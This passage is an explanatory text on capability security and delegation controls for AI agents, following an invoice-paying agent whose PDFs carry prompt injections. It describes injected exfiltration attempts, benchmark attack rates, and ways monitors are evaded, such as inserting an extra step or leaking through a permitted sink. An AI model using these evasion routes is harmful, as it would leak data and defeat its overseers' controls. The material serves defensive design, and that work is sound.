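In the `cp` example, the user's command shell passes two file names to `cp`, which opens the files itself and so needs permission to open any file the user might name. In the `cat` example, the shell opens both files and passes the open files to `cat`, which needs no other access. Unix still gives `cat` all the user's permissions.

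The invoice agent can have the same fault as Hardy's compiler, because the supplier names an account and the company's login supplies the permission to pay it. Suppose the purchasing system instead gives the agent a "payer" when a manager approves a purchase order with a supplier called Birch Paper. The payer is a capability that can pay only Birch Paper's registered account. It doesn't accept an account number, so the one in the PDF has no effect.

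A forged bill could still make the agent pay Birch Paper for goods it never sent. If the agent held payers for 400 suppliers at once, text in a PDF could also influence which one the model chose. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) similarly argues that someone who tries every key on the ring at each door can be confused just as Hardy's compiler was, so a program has to remember what each capability is for.

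### Four ways to obtain a reference

The object-capability model, which Mark Miller sets out in his 2006 doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition*, generalises Hardy's solution into a set of rules. An object is a piece of running software with its own code and private state, such as a process or a small component inside a program. Objects affect one another only by sending messages, and an object can send a message only to something it has a reference to. The reference identifies its target, grants permission to use it and provides the means of reaching it, and these three functions cannot be separated.

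Miller distinguishes references from data. Anyone who can work out a number has it, whether the number is 7 or someone's private key. A reference must not work like that, so the system must prevent a program from turning a guessed number or name into one. An object can obtain a reference in only four ways:

- Initial conditions: The reference exists when the system starts. An administrator might set up the company's payment software with a reference to the main bank account.
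- Parenthood: An object that creates another gets the only reference to it. If the invoice agent creates a working folder, nothing else can reach that folder yet.
- Endowment: An object can give its own references to something it creates. The agent can start a sub-agent that already holds a reference to one PDF.
- Introduction: An object can send a reference in a message. The agent can send the sub-agent a reference to a purchase order, but only if it already has references to both.

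Miller summarises the rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If two groups of objects have no references between them and no third object can reach both, they can never become connected. An auditor can therefore draw the objects as points and the references as arrows, and see which parts of the system the sub-agent cannot reach.

### Weaker permissions and an off switch

A reference gives its holder full and permanent use of its target. To give the agent less than that, the company puts another object in between. This pseudocode defines two such objects:

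```
function limited_payer(account, payee, left):
    function pay(amount, invoice):
        if amount <= 0 or amount > left: refuse
        left = left - amount
        account.transfer(payee, amount, invoice)
    return pay

function revocable(target):
    enabled = true
    function forward(request):
        if not enabled: refuse
        return target(request)
    function switch_off():
        enabled = false
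    return forward, switch_off

pay_birch = limited_payer(main_account, birch_paper, 5000)
agent_pays, stop = revocable(pay_birch)
```

The first function makes a wrapper, `pay`, which has a reference to the main account. Whoever holds `pay` can only use it to send money to Birch Paper, up to a total of 5,000 euros. Deriving a weaker permission from a stronger one in this way is called attenuation. The wrapper has to handle one request at a time, because two simultaneous requests could otherwise both pass the check before either reduced the amount left.

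The second function makes a forwarder, which passes on requests until someone switches it off. Miller credits the pattern to Redell, who described it in 1974. The company gives `agent_pays` to the agent and keeps `stop`. If the agent passes `agent_pays` to a sub-agent, calling `stop` cuts off both agents, because both have only the forwarder.

The forwarder works the same way whether or not its target is a wrapper. Someone who wants to limit payments to office hours can add a third object without changing the other two or asking the bank to support that limit.

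A simple forwarder protects the company only if the target never gives out a reference to itself. If the bank software returned a receipt object containing a reference to the main account, and `pay` passed the receipt on, the agent could use that reference to avoid both the limit and the switch. Miller's remedy is a membrane, which wraps every reference that crosses it in either direction and ties all the wrappers to one switch. It lets plain data through unwrapped, because the switch can't remove data that a program has already received.

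*Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (2017) introduced the first program logic (a formal system for reasoning about code) for proving that some object capability patterns protect an object's private state from unknown and untrusted code.

### What an agent can cause through others

Miller separates permission, which is what an object can do directly, from authority, which includes what it can cause others to do. The sub-agent that reads PDFs has no payer. But if the invoice agent pays whatever the sub-agent reports, the sub-agent has the authority to make payments, and so does anyone who can mislead it with a PDF.

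Nobody can generally calculate a program's exact future authority, because it depends on how every other program will behave. Miller uses two upper limits instead:

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

EA is the authority the program will actually have. TA is a limit on that authority based only on which objects hold which references, assuming that every object might do anything it can. BA is a tighter limit because it is also based on the code of some objects that someone has read and trusts. X ⊆ Y means that everything in X is also in Y.

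Suppose the agent holds payers for three suppliers, with 5,000, 2,000 and 1,000 euros left. TA includes emptying the main account, because each payer has a reference to it and might pass that reference on. But an auditor can see from the six lines of `limited_payer` that it never does. BA is therefore limited to paying those three suppliers the remaining 8,000 euros. The main attraction of this approach for agents is that the auditor can establish this limit without predicting what the language model will do.

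### From a 1966 paper to working systems

The idea comes from Dennis and Van Horn at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966) dealt with computers that many people used at once. In their design, every computation has a list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry points to a resource and states what the computation may do with it, such as read, write or execute a segment of memory. The program uses an entry by giving its position in the list. The operating system controls the list, so a program can't add an entry that nobody granted.

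Dennis and Van Horn wanted to let programmers test faulty software without risking their other files. A computation could start another and grant it some of its own capabilities, optionally with reduced access, but not any it lacked. It could also pass one capability to a protected routine, which then ran with its own C-list plus that capability. This design was about eleven years old when Tymshare lost its billing data. If Tymshare's compiler had worked this way, its C-list would have included a capability for STAT, and the customer would have passed it one for the debugging file.

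Hardy's company, Key Logic, built an operating system called KeyKOS entirely on capabilities. Hardy reports that such systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists, although Key Logic was selling KeyKOS. Three later systems apply the idea at different levels:

- seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system. According to the seL4 whitepaper, a program can operate on a system object only by using a capability for it. Even processor time works this way. A device driver might get 3 microseconds in every 10, so it can never use more than 30% of the processor.
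- Capsicum adds capabilities to FreeBSD, a Unix system. Watson, Anderson and colleagues, in *Capsicum* (2010), describe a mode that a process can enter but never leave. Inside it, the process can't open a file by its full path or look up other processes by number. It works with files that are already open, each with a set of about 60 possible rights that can only shrink. About ten lines of code were enough to confine tcpdump, a network tool with a history of security flaws, and system calls became only a few percent slower.
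- CHERI puts capabilities into the processor. It replaces ordinary memory addresses with references that have fixed bounds and that software can't forge. The University of Cambridge and SRI International developed it over more than 15 years, according to SemiWiki, a semiconductor trade site. CHERIoT, a version for small devices, announced its first chips in March 2026.

Capsicum would suit the sub-agent that reads PDFs. The company could start it with one PDF open for reading, a channel for its answer and a connection to the model, then switch it into the restricted mode. An injection in the PDF could still corrupt the answer, but it could not make the sub-agent open the company's other files. CHERI is less directly useful here because it protects regions of memory and does not represent suppliers or payments.

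Capsicum and CHERI are both hybrids. Processes outside Capsicum's restricted mode keep their ambient authority, and CHERI, as LWN reports, works alongside existing operating systems and programming languages. This makes them easier to adopt, but they protect only the software that uses them. Hardy thought that adding capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. Watson and colleagues chose a hybrid so that developers could convert programs gradually, and the ten-line change to tcpdump is good evidence for that choice.

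### Are capabilities just access lists?

Access rights can be written as a table with a row for each program and a column for each resource, where each cell lists what that program may do with that resource. An access-control list is a column of this table, and a C-list is a row. Because both describe the same table, many textbooks and researchers have treated them as equivalent.

Miller and colleagues reply that the table shows the permissions at one moment, but not how they can change or how a program refers to a resource. With an access-control list, the program names the resource, as the compiler named BILL, and the system separately checks whether the program has permission. A capability both names the resource and gives permission to use it, and rearranging the table cannot give an access-control list this property.

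They describe two further differences in what systems usually do. Access-control lists usually name user accounts instead of individual running programs, because listing programs would mean updating the list whenever one starts. And whoever can change one entry can usually change the whole list, whereas the holder of a capability controls only that capability. Neither difference follows from the table. Now that a platform can give every running agent its own certificate, a bank could put individual instances on its list, though it would have to change the list after every restart. The difference in naming therefore holds up best.

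The seL4 whitepaper calls the confused deputy "unsolvable" with access-control lists. That is too strong for any single program, since Hardy's compiler could have protected the billing file by switching to the user's authority before writing the user's output. Hardy's evidence supports the narrower claim that programmers who rely on such lists have to find and fix each case themselves.

### Can capabilities keep a secret?

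The second objection is that nobody can stop capabilities from spreading. Its best-known version comes from a 1984 paper by Boebert, which Miller and colleagues examine in detail. Suppose a secret program may read public files but must never write to them, in case it leaks secrets. A public program may write to public files. Boebert's attack works like this:

1. The public program has a capability to write to a public file. It stores a copy of that capability in the file.
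2. The secret program reads the file, which it is allowed to do, and obtains the capability.
3. The secret program uses the capability to write secrets into the public file.

The attack depends on a program being able to store a capability anywhere it can store data. Most capability systems treat capabilities and data differently, so permission to read a file's data doesn't include permission to take capabilities out of it, and step 2 fails. The rule for introductions also helps, because a program can pass a capability only to something it already has a reference to. Shapiro and Weber proved in 2000 that the design of EROS, a successor to KeyKOS, can confine a program.

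The objection is still correct where a capability is just a string. Anyone who sees the string can copy it into an email, and rules about references won't detect the copying. Many tokens that agents use on the internet are strings like this, so the objection matters more for the invoice agent than it did for KeyKOS.

Miller and Shapiro also limit their claim in two ways. It covers only communication that the system's rules recognise, so it excludes hidden signals such as deliberately varying how long a task takes. It also covers only programs that start in an environment the customer controls. They compare such a program to a calculator bought in a box. The buyer may not trust the manufacturer, but can see that no wires come out of the box. The buyer cannot inspect a calculator on the manufacturer's website in this way. A sub-agent that sends each PDF to a model on another company's servers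 is more like the calculator on the website.

### Can anyone take a capability back?

The third objection is that a capability, once given, is permanent. Miller and colleagues accept that nobody can take back the reference itself. But if the reference points to a forwarder, switching off the forwarder makes the reference useless, which has the same effect. Each forwarder adds a step to every request, but KeyKOS and EROS avoided most of the delay by caching where a chain of forwarders ended.

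This works only if the company sets up the forwarder before giving the agent access. If the agent already has a direct reference to the main account, it can keep using that reference after a forwarder is added. Switching off the forwarder also can't reverse a payment or erase what the agent has read.

Karger and Herbert proposed in 1984 that a security officer investigating a compromised object should be able to list everyone with access to it. Miller points out that this list would omit anyone who reaches the object through a forwarder, even though using forwarders is good practice. A list of direct permissions is therefore misleading, but knowing that doesn't provide the officer with a better one. The invoice agent's payers would have to keep their own records, and those records would need signatures to be attributable to a person or an agent.

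In a reply on a cryptography mailing list, Gutmann (2015) was unimpressed by the paper as a whole, writing that anyone who picks examples carefully and proposes theoretical solutions can "demolish" all sorts of myths. The criticism is unfair to the paper's logic, because the objections the paper addresses were claims of impossibility, which a single working system refutes. It is fairer about practice, since most people still use operating systems in which a program runs with all of its user's permissions, more than half a century after Dennis and Van Horn.

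### Nine conditions

Unix has a feature called "capabilities" that splits the administrator's powers into separate pieces. One piece, CAP_KILL, lets a process send signals to any other process without the usual permission checks, as a 2025 talk at BSDCan, a conference on Unix systems, explains. It refers to no particular process, so it isn't a capability in Hardy's sense. The word alone therefore says little about a system. The first and last conditions in this list come from Miller's thesis, and the other seven from the paper by Miller and colleagues:

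1. Unforgeable references: A program can't make a working reference out of a number or name, or read another object's private state.
2. Naming carries permission: Referring to a resource always conveys the permission to use it. This is the best protection against confused deputies.
3. No ambient authority: A program has to select the permission it uses for each action. Without this, a program that serves two parties can't keep their permissions apart. Condition 2 guarantees it.
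4. Separate instances: Each running instance has its own permissions, and programs can create new instances with fewer.
5. New resources: The system can protect things that programs create while it runs, such as individual files. Least privilege requires both this and condition 4.
6. Control by the holder: A program manages the permissions it holds, instead of editing a list kept with each resource.
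7. Composition: An object can stand in for a resource, so that programmers can build wrappers and forwarders. Revocation depends on this.
8. Controlled passing: A program can pass a permission only to something it already has a reference to. Confinement depends on this.
9. Isolated loading: New code starts with only the references that its creator supplies.

Ordinary Unix file permissions meet only condition 5 of the paper's seven. SPKI, a format for signed permission certificates, does better but fails conditions 2 and 8, because a certificate's holder can send a copy to anyone. Open files in Unix come close to meeting all seven, although an access-control list governs the channels through which processes pass them. Java fails condition 9 because its programs can always reach certain built-in classes by name. Some of those classes provide real power over the system, which a company that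 loads a stranger's Java code can't withhold.

None of the nine conditions provides a way to compare two permissions. A wrapper whose only reference is to the Birch Paper payer can't do more than that payer. But suppose an auditor finds two payers that the company made separately. One can send 5,000 euros to Birch Paper, and the other can send 3,000 euros to any paper supplier. The auditor has to read the code of both to find out that the second has a lower limit but a wider choice of payees.

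## Ordering permissions so that delegation can only narrow them

An auditor could compare the two payers without reading their code if the company wrote each permission as data, for example as a set of payees and a spending limit. The first payer would be ({Birch Paper}, 5,000) and the second ({all paper suppliers}, 3,000). Permission a is at most as strong as permission b, written a ≤ b, if b's set includes all of a's payees and a's limit is no higher than b's. Neither payer is weaker than the other, because each allows a payment that the other does not. The strongest permission that is at most as strong as both is ({Birch Paper}, 3,000), and a sub-agent that holds it can make only payments that both payers allow.

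### Orders, meets and lattices

The relation ≤ is a partial order if it satisfies three conditions:

- Reflexive: a ≤ a.
- Antisymmetric: If a ≤ b and b ≤ a, then a and b are the same permission.
- Transitive: If a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c.

"Partial" means that some pairs, like the two payers, have no order between them. The meet of two permissions, a ⊓ b, is their greatest lower bound, which lies below both and above every other permission below both. The join, a ⊔ b, is their least upper bound, the weakest permission above both. A lattice is a partial order in which any two elements have a meet and a join.

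Delegation should use only the meet. The join of the two payers' permissions is ({all paper suppliers}, 5,000), which allows a payment of 4,000 euros to a supplier other than Birch Paper. Neither permission allows that payment, so software that combined them by taking the join would create new authority.

Computer security has used lattices since *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) ordered security classes to control where information could go. In a simple case, described in the *Cryptologic Quarterly* article *Examples of Lattices*, a secrecy label pairs a classification level with a set of categories. The greatest lower bound, or meet, of two labels has the lower of their levels and the categories they share. Software can likewise find the meet of two permissions with several parts by taking the meet of each part separately.

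### One meet, worked through

Suppose the invoice agent may read and pay bills in the folder invoices/2026, with at most 10 calls, until 18:00. It starts a sub-agent that asks for more:

| Part | Invoice agent holds | Sub-agent asks for | Meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | read, pay | read, send | read |
| Folder | invoices/2026 | invoices | invoices/2026 |
| Calls | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Expires | 18:00 | 20:00 | 18:00 |

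The sub-agent can't send messages because the invoice agent can't, and it can't pay because it didn't request that permission. It gets the smaller folder, the lower call limit and the earlier expiry time.

Software can compare permissions only if the meaning of their names is defined. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for systems of agents, notes that "read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records", and requires each deployment to define how it compares such scopes. A careless definition can be dangerous. For example, software that only checked whether one folder name begins with another would treat invoices/2026-drafts as part of invoices/2026.

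Tasks described in free text are harder still to compare. If the invoice agent tells its sub-agent to "sort out the Birch Paper bill", comparing sets of permissions cannot show whether that instruction stays within the invoice agent's own task. *SentinelAgent* (2026), a system for checking delegation between agents, uses exact checks for structured permissions and a probabilistic test for whether a description in ordinary language preserves the original intent.

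Software can also reject any request that is not below the parent's permission, which uses the order without computing a meet. *AgentCap* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls, does this and treats a request for wider authority as malformed. Rejection reveals the problem immediately but requires somebody to write a second request, whereas with a meet the sub-agent starts work and may discover only later that it can't send anything.

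Taking the meet with the parent's permission only sets an upper limit on what the sub-agent can receive. If the sub-agent had asked to pay bills, the meet would have included payment, although reading a PDF doesn't require it. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) prevents this by requiring each child's grant to be below the meet of the parent's grant and the needs of the subtask, which someone still has to state correctly.

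### The same rule for agent skills

Skills are third-party extensions that add abilities to an agent, such as searching the web or querying a database. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, gives each skill one of four access levels for each of eight kinds of resource, including files, the network and the command shell. The levels form a chain:

NONE < READ < WRITE < ADMIN

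The meet of two permission levels is the lower one, and software compares two skills resource by resource. If one skill has WRITE for files and READ for the network, and another has READ for files and WRITE for the network, neither is weaker, and their meet has READ for both resources. A skill that calls another may pass on at most its own level for each resource, so by induction no skill in a chain can exceed the first skill's level for any resource.

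This lattice has only 4⁸ = 65,536 elements, and comparing any two takes eight steps, but it is coarse. Because WRITE includes READ, a company can't let a skill add entries to a log without also letting it read the log. A set of separate actions can include writing without reading.

Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, checks a skill before installation by estimating the access its code needs and comparing that with what the skill declares. On a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, it raised no false alarms and had an F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and misses) of 96.15%, which corresponds to catching 250 of the malicious skills. The score doesn't measure the lattice alone, because the tool also searches for known attack patterns. The tool can miss a skill that builds a web address or a shell command while running. Bhardwaj specifies a sandbox that would enforce the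 levels at run time but has not built it.

### Why prohibitions accumulate

The Agentic Principal Chain (APC), the model in Muruaga's *Bounded Agents*, adds prohibitions to the order. It defines the scope of a principal as S = (R, A, D, X):

- R is the set of resources the principal may use.
- A is the set of action types it may perform, such as reading or sending.
- D is the set of data classifications it may handle.
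- X is a set of pairs of action types that may not both occur in one session.

The meet of two scopes is

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

A shorter list in R, A or D is a weaker permission because these list what the principal may do, whereas a longer list in X is weaker because X lists what the principal may not do. Suppose the invoice agent may not combine reading with sending, and its sub-agent's role forbids combining reading with deleting. Taking the union of the two X lists keeps both prohibitions. Their intersection would be empty, so the agent could remove both prohibitions by delegating. If X listed the permitted pairs instead, delegation could intersect the X lists like the others.

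At each hop, infrastructure outside the agents computes the new scope as the meet of the delegator's scope and a scope for the receiver's role. The meet is associative and commutative, so the order of the hops does not affect the final scope. It is also idempotent (a ⊓ a = a), so applying the same limit twice changes nothing.

### The proof that reach never grows

Scopes alone don't limit how much damage an agent can do with the resources it has. APC therefore also rates each resource r from 0 to 1 by the harm its misuse could cause, written blast(r), and gives each principal a ceiling on the total. The reach of a principal p is the set of resources that its scope includes and its remaining budget can cover:

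reach(p) = R(p) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ ceiling(p) − used(p)}

Muruaga proves that reach(pᵢ) ⊆ reach(pᵢ₋₁) for every hop in a chain p₀, p₁, …, pₙ, where p₀ is the person who starts the task. The argument for the first hop has four steps:

1. R(p₁) ⊆ R(p₀), because the meet intersects the resources.
2. ceiling(p₁) ≤ ceiling(p₀), because ceilings can only fall along the chain.
3. used(p₁) ≥ used(p₀), because the child inherits whatever the parent has already used.
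4. By steps 2 and 3, the child's remaining budget is no larger than the parent's, so any resource that fits the child's budget also fits the parent's. Both parts of the child's reach are therefore subsets of the parent's, and so is their intersection.

The same four steps apply to every later hop, so by induction the last agent's reach lies within that of the person who started the task.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Suppose the invoice agent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.3, which leaves 0.7. Its sub-agent has a ceiling of 0.8. If the sub-agent inherits the 0.3, it has 0.5 left. If its count starts again at zero, it has 0.8 left and can access a resource rated 0.75 that the invoice agent no longer can.

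The theorem doesn't require delegation to narrow permissions. A chain of eight agents that each pass on all their permissions satisfies it, so least privilege still depends on sensible roles. Muruaga ran 99 test scenarios with chains of two to eight hops, and all gave the expected decision. Muruaga has not yet had the proofs checked by computer.

### One careless hop

The induction requires child ≤ parent at every hop. In NostrAgent, the identity system by Larsen and Moghaddam, a grant may leave its resources or actions unrestricted, and the software compares each grant only with the one before it. If the company limits the invoice agent to invoices/2026, the agent passes on a grant with no resource limit, and the next agent passes on a grant for invoices/2019, the original limit is lost. Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge this. Named capabilities do narrow along the whole chain, because the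 software rejects an empty capability list.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, avoids the problem by intersecting every set of permissions in the chain when an agent acts:

K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

An unrestricted set in the middle of the chain has no effect, because intersecting with it leaves the other permissions unchanged. The software first drops any expired permissions, and a child's permission may not last longer than its parent's. The software must check the whole chain for each action, so the work grows in proportion to the chain's length.

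Tallam's further claim that this rule "forecloses" the confused deputy problem is too strong. Hardy's compiler needed to write to the statistics file, which its customers presumably had no permission to change. Intersecting the compiler's permissions with the customer's would have protected the billing data but stopped the compiler from recording statistics. Intersection suits a sub-agent that does part of its parent's job, but a service with duties of its own needs separate permissions for them, as Hardy proposed.

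### Why a count of calls cannot simply be copied

The invoice agent can let two sub-agents read the same folder without creating any new authority. But it has to divide a limit of 10 calls between them, just as Zhu and Wang's rule divides spending among forked agents. The proof about reach doesn't limit the total across several children of the same parent, because it only compares agents along one chain.

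Some credentials leave this problem to other software. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for agent identity and delegation, a token's 50-cent budget is a ceiling for that token, but the verifier doesn't add up what the holder has spent. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* instead applies the same rule as Zhu and Wang.

Splitting the budget is not enough when messages get lost. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which an agent may make two payments and allots one each to workers A and B:

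1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The controlling software decides that A has failed and returns A's unit to the parent, which gives it to B.
4. B makes another payment.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The agents have now made three payments with a budget of two, although every allocation looked correct. Zhu and Wang solve this by keeping the unit charged while the outcome is uncertain. The software can release the unit only with proof that the payment did not happen. Otherwise, it must eventually write the unit off.

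*FactGate* (2026), a gateway that limits how much data agents can see, makes all descendants of a task draw on one shared ledger instead. No unit is then stuck with a worker that doesn't need it, but every worker must be able to reach the ledger. Zhu and Wang prove that a shared unit can't safely remain available to workers that have lost contact with one another, because two of them might both spend it. For payments, splitting the budget and accepting some unused units seems better.

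### Permitted actions that combine

Suppose the invoice agent may read supplier contracts and email suppliers. An attacker injects an instruction to email one supplier's prices to another. Both actions are within the agent's scope, and within the scope of any sub-agent that inherits both permissions. The order compares grants one action at a time, so narrowing them doesn't prevent this unless it removes one of the two actions.

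*Runaway Reaction* (2026) shows that every skill in a safe combination is safe, but that skills which are safe separately can be harmful together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents that can't reach a forbidden goal separately may reach it together. The smallest example has three capabilities, two of which jointly produce the third. An ordinary diagram of arrows can't represent this, because an arrow from "read contracts" to "leak prices" would mean that reading alone is enough, so a policy has to name the combination.

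APC does so with X, and Muruaga calls the resulting limit composition closure. The infrastructure records which action types have occurred in the session and refuses any proposed action that would complete a forbidden pair. Agents can't reset or edit the record, and it covers earlier hops in the chain. If reading and then sending is forbidden, for example, a sub-agent can't do the reading while its parent does the sending.

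Muruaga proves that this works under three conditions. For each forbidden outcome, X must contain at least one pair of actions that the outcome needs. The infrastructure must check proposals one at a time, and X must not change during the session. If a sequence of approved actions produced a forbidden outcome, it would contain both actions of some pair in X. This is impossible, because the infrastructure would have refused the later action when the agent proposed it, since the earlier one was already in the record.

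Attackers can avoid a forbidden pair of action types by adding a step. For example, an agent might read a secret, write it to a shared file and then send the file to a colleague without using any forbidden pair. APC therefore also forbids some ordered sequences of three or more action types.

The restriction on pairs also blocks some harmless work. An agent that emails a supplier in the morning can't read a contract in the afternoon of the same session, even though the email couldn't have contained anything from the contract. So that agents can do their jobs, APC lifts the restriction on a pair if the declared task explicitly authorises both actions. The company must set these exceptions before the session starts. If the agent's job is to read contracts and email suppliers about them, the exception removes the protection that job needs.

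The record also lasts only one session, so an agent could read a contract on Monday and email its contents on Tuesday. An invoice agent that restarts every night would have to store the record with its durable identity, which Muruaga leaves to future work.

### Violations that no single run reveals

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested whether a record of earlier actions makes a difference. They ran an agent based on Qwen3-30B on a calendar task in which the user had agreed to share only a limited amount of information. Without a guard, the agent shared too much in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the user's purpose, it did so in 20 of 60. With a guard that added up everything the agent had shared, it never did, and the guard blocked none of 120 harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never shared too much, so the benefit depends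 heavily on the model.

Pandey and colleagues also describe a violation that such a guard can't catch. A scheduling assistant may tell outsiders which slots are free but not why others are busy. Suppose it offers 10 o'clock in a run where a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and 11 in a run where the same slot is a confidential interview. Each offer is acceptable on its own, but the difference reveals something about the interview. They prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this kind.

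When nine language models saw the steps of such runs one by one, eight approved every step in all 30 trials. When the models saw both runs together, eight of the nine flagged the violation every time. Comparing runs takes extra computation, and a company would often have to create the second run artificially. A simpler remedy is a wrapper that shows the assistant only free and busy times, so that the reason can't influence its choice.

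### How well the Agentic Principal Chain performed

Muruaga's evaluation has 3,154 instances. They include the 99 delegation chains, two sets of fixed attacks, two experiments in AgentDojo (a test environment in which agents handle email, banking, travel and workplace chat) and 43 variants of attacks that Muruaga designed.

In the main security experiment, the test software inserts the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate tool call, as if the attacker controlled the model, so the results do not depend on whether a model falls for an injection. Across 609 combinations of task and attack, attempts to send data or money out succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without APC, depending on the setting, and never with it. APC cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of attacks that altered records or bookings from 90.5% to 12.1%. Of the 18 attacks that still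 succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the user's own task, and four succeeded because X lacked the pair for reading and deleting.

On InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 fixed cases, APC blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. But 60.4% of the 510 cases of direct harm got through, because they needed only one permitted action. A payment to the wrong account is the same kind of attack, and APC doesn't check the arguments of a call, so the company would still need a payer with a fixed account. Removing a single pair from X let 39.9% of the data theft attempts through, so the protection depends heavily on whoever writes the list.

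The main drawback is that the agent completes fewer legitimate tasks. In 949 AgentDojo cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the actions that needed approval, and by 13.9 points when the software refused those actions. In the banking setting, which is closest to the invoice agent, it fell from 68.8% to 58.8% with approval and 50.0% with refusal. On an idle laptop, 99% of authorisation decisions took at most 0.24 milliseconds, excluding network delays, which is far less time than a call to a language model takes.

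Writing the rules takes work too. Each setting needed three to nine forbidden pairs and up to eight longer sequences. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based guard for tool calls, also found that designing rules took more effort than running them. When its developers removed the rules about combinations, the guard still judged single actions correctly but failed on combined ones.

The lack of successful attacks against APC is weaker evidence for composition closure than it looks. Muruaga also ran Progent, which limits individual tool calls with handwritten policies, and no attacks succeeded against it either, with similar rates of task completion. Muruaga wrote APC's rules for these benchmarks and corrected faulty ones before the final runs, so APC is likely to do worse against unfamiliar attacks.

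APC assumes that no attacker can take over the identity provider, the software that makes and enforces decisions, the signed policy, the approval service or the audit store. Muruaga tested parts of this boundary by forging or altering the signed permissions, reusing approvals and acting while the audit store was unreachable, and APC blocked every attack. APC also depends on people to rate the resources, complete X and assign every tool to the right action type. On the ASB benchmark, it blocked all 200 disruptive attacks but only 140 of 200 stealthy ones, because two data-export tools had been assigned to the ordinary "write" type.

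### DelegateGuard and its limit

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, describe a reference monitor that also controls the kinds of data an agent may move and where it may send them. Each capability has a holder, a purpose, a set of data labels, a set of operations, a set of sinks (destinations for data) and a remaining delegation depth. The monitor creates a child grant Gc from a parent grant Gp only if all these conditions hold:

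- purpose(Gc) is the same as purpose(Gp) or a sub-purpose of it
- labels(Gc) ⊆ labels(Gp)
- operations(Gc) ⊆ operations(Gp)
- sinks(Gc) ⊆ sinks(Gp)
- depth(Gc) < depth(Gp)

The last condition is strict, so an agent with depth 2 can start a chain of at most two hops. If the invoice agent's sinks are the bank and the company's own records, no descendant can get a grant that includes an outside email address. The monitor also rejects any action if someone has revoked a capability earlier in the chain.

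Tran-Truong and colleagues state a limit of this rule as Proposition 1. It covers any monitor whose decisions depend on the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain, but not on the content or quantity of the data. If such a monitor permits a sink that an outsider can observe, it leaks a secret through that sink in at least one run.

The proof compares two messages to that sink. The first is harmless and allowed, and at least one such message must exist, or the sink would not be permitted. The second is the same except that its content is a secret. The monitor receives identical inputs for both, so it allows the second too, and the outsider reads the secret.

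For the invoice agent, one such sink is the reference field of a bank transfer, which the supplier sees. An injection could make the agent pay the right amount to the right account but put a competitor's price in the reference. The proof assumes that the secret has the same label as the harmless message, so trustworthy labels can stop some leaks, but not if the agent declares them itself or if one label covers both prices. The same argument applies to APC whenever the declared task lifts a forbidden pair.

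The evaluation combined five office workflows, three ways of delivering an injection and three kinds of violation into 45 attacked traces (recorded sequences of actions), each with a harmless counterpart. The monitor blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 harmless actions. Tran-Truong and colleagues present this only as a check that the code follows its specification, because every attack attempted something the grant excluded. Two small open models proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of the 45 traces, respectively.

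A more realistic study had 90 runs, in which agents based on Qwen2.5-7B exchanged messages and could revise a plan after a refusal. Without restrictions, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked workflows. With DelegateGuard, it leaked in 9 of 45, and the agents completed all 45 harmless tasks. As Proposition 1 predicts, all nine leaks came from code review, where the legitimate sink is a publicly readable comment. The check takes one or two microseconds.

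In a separate test with scripted agents, a fixed list of allowed sinks also reduced leaks to 0.20, so most of the benefit there came from limiting destinations. DelegateGuard correctly refused ten further actions that the list allowed. Five came from workers whose task the user had cancelled, and five sent the wrong kind of data to an allowed sink. A monitor that searched the content for secrets stopped every leak but let only 20% of harmless tasks finish, because it also blocked legitimate messages that contained confidential data.

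DelegateGuard trusts the adapter, the software that turns a user's request into the first grant. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested adapter mistakes and found that one unnecessary external sink let 30 of the 45 attacks through. They did not measure how often a real adapter would make such mistakes. They also assume that connectors (the software that fetches data) attach correct labels, that no attacker can alter the monitor, and that every message, file write and network connection passes through it.

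### Reading one bill

At 14:00 the invoice agent starts the sub-agent with the grant from the worked meet: read on invoices/2026, 10 calls, until 18:00. The ledger moves all 10 calls to the sub-agent, so the invoice agent can't use them as well. The PDF contains an injected instruction to email the company's price list to an outside address. The sub-agent proposes this, and the monitor refuses because the grant doesn't include sending. The sub-agent then tries to start a helper that can send, and the monitor refuses that too.

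The injection can still affect what the sub-agent reports. The company protects the reference field by having its payment software fill it in from the purchase order, so the model cannot control its content.

The invoice agent then reads the supplier's contract under a separate grant, confirms the price and pays the bill. Its last step is to email the supplier a payment notice, but the company forbids any session from both reading contracts and sending email. The monitor blocks the email, but the bank has already made the payment.

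## Typed effects: rejecting forbidden actions before a program runs

The monitor allowed the payment and then blocked the notice because it examined each action only when the agent proposed it. If the agent wrote one short program that read the contract, paid the bill and emailed the supplier, software could check all three steps before running any of them, and would block the payment too if the email was forbidden. Some agents already write programs like this, with loops and conditions around their tool calls. To check such a program, the software must work out what it could do without running it.

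### Types that record effects

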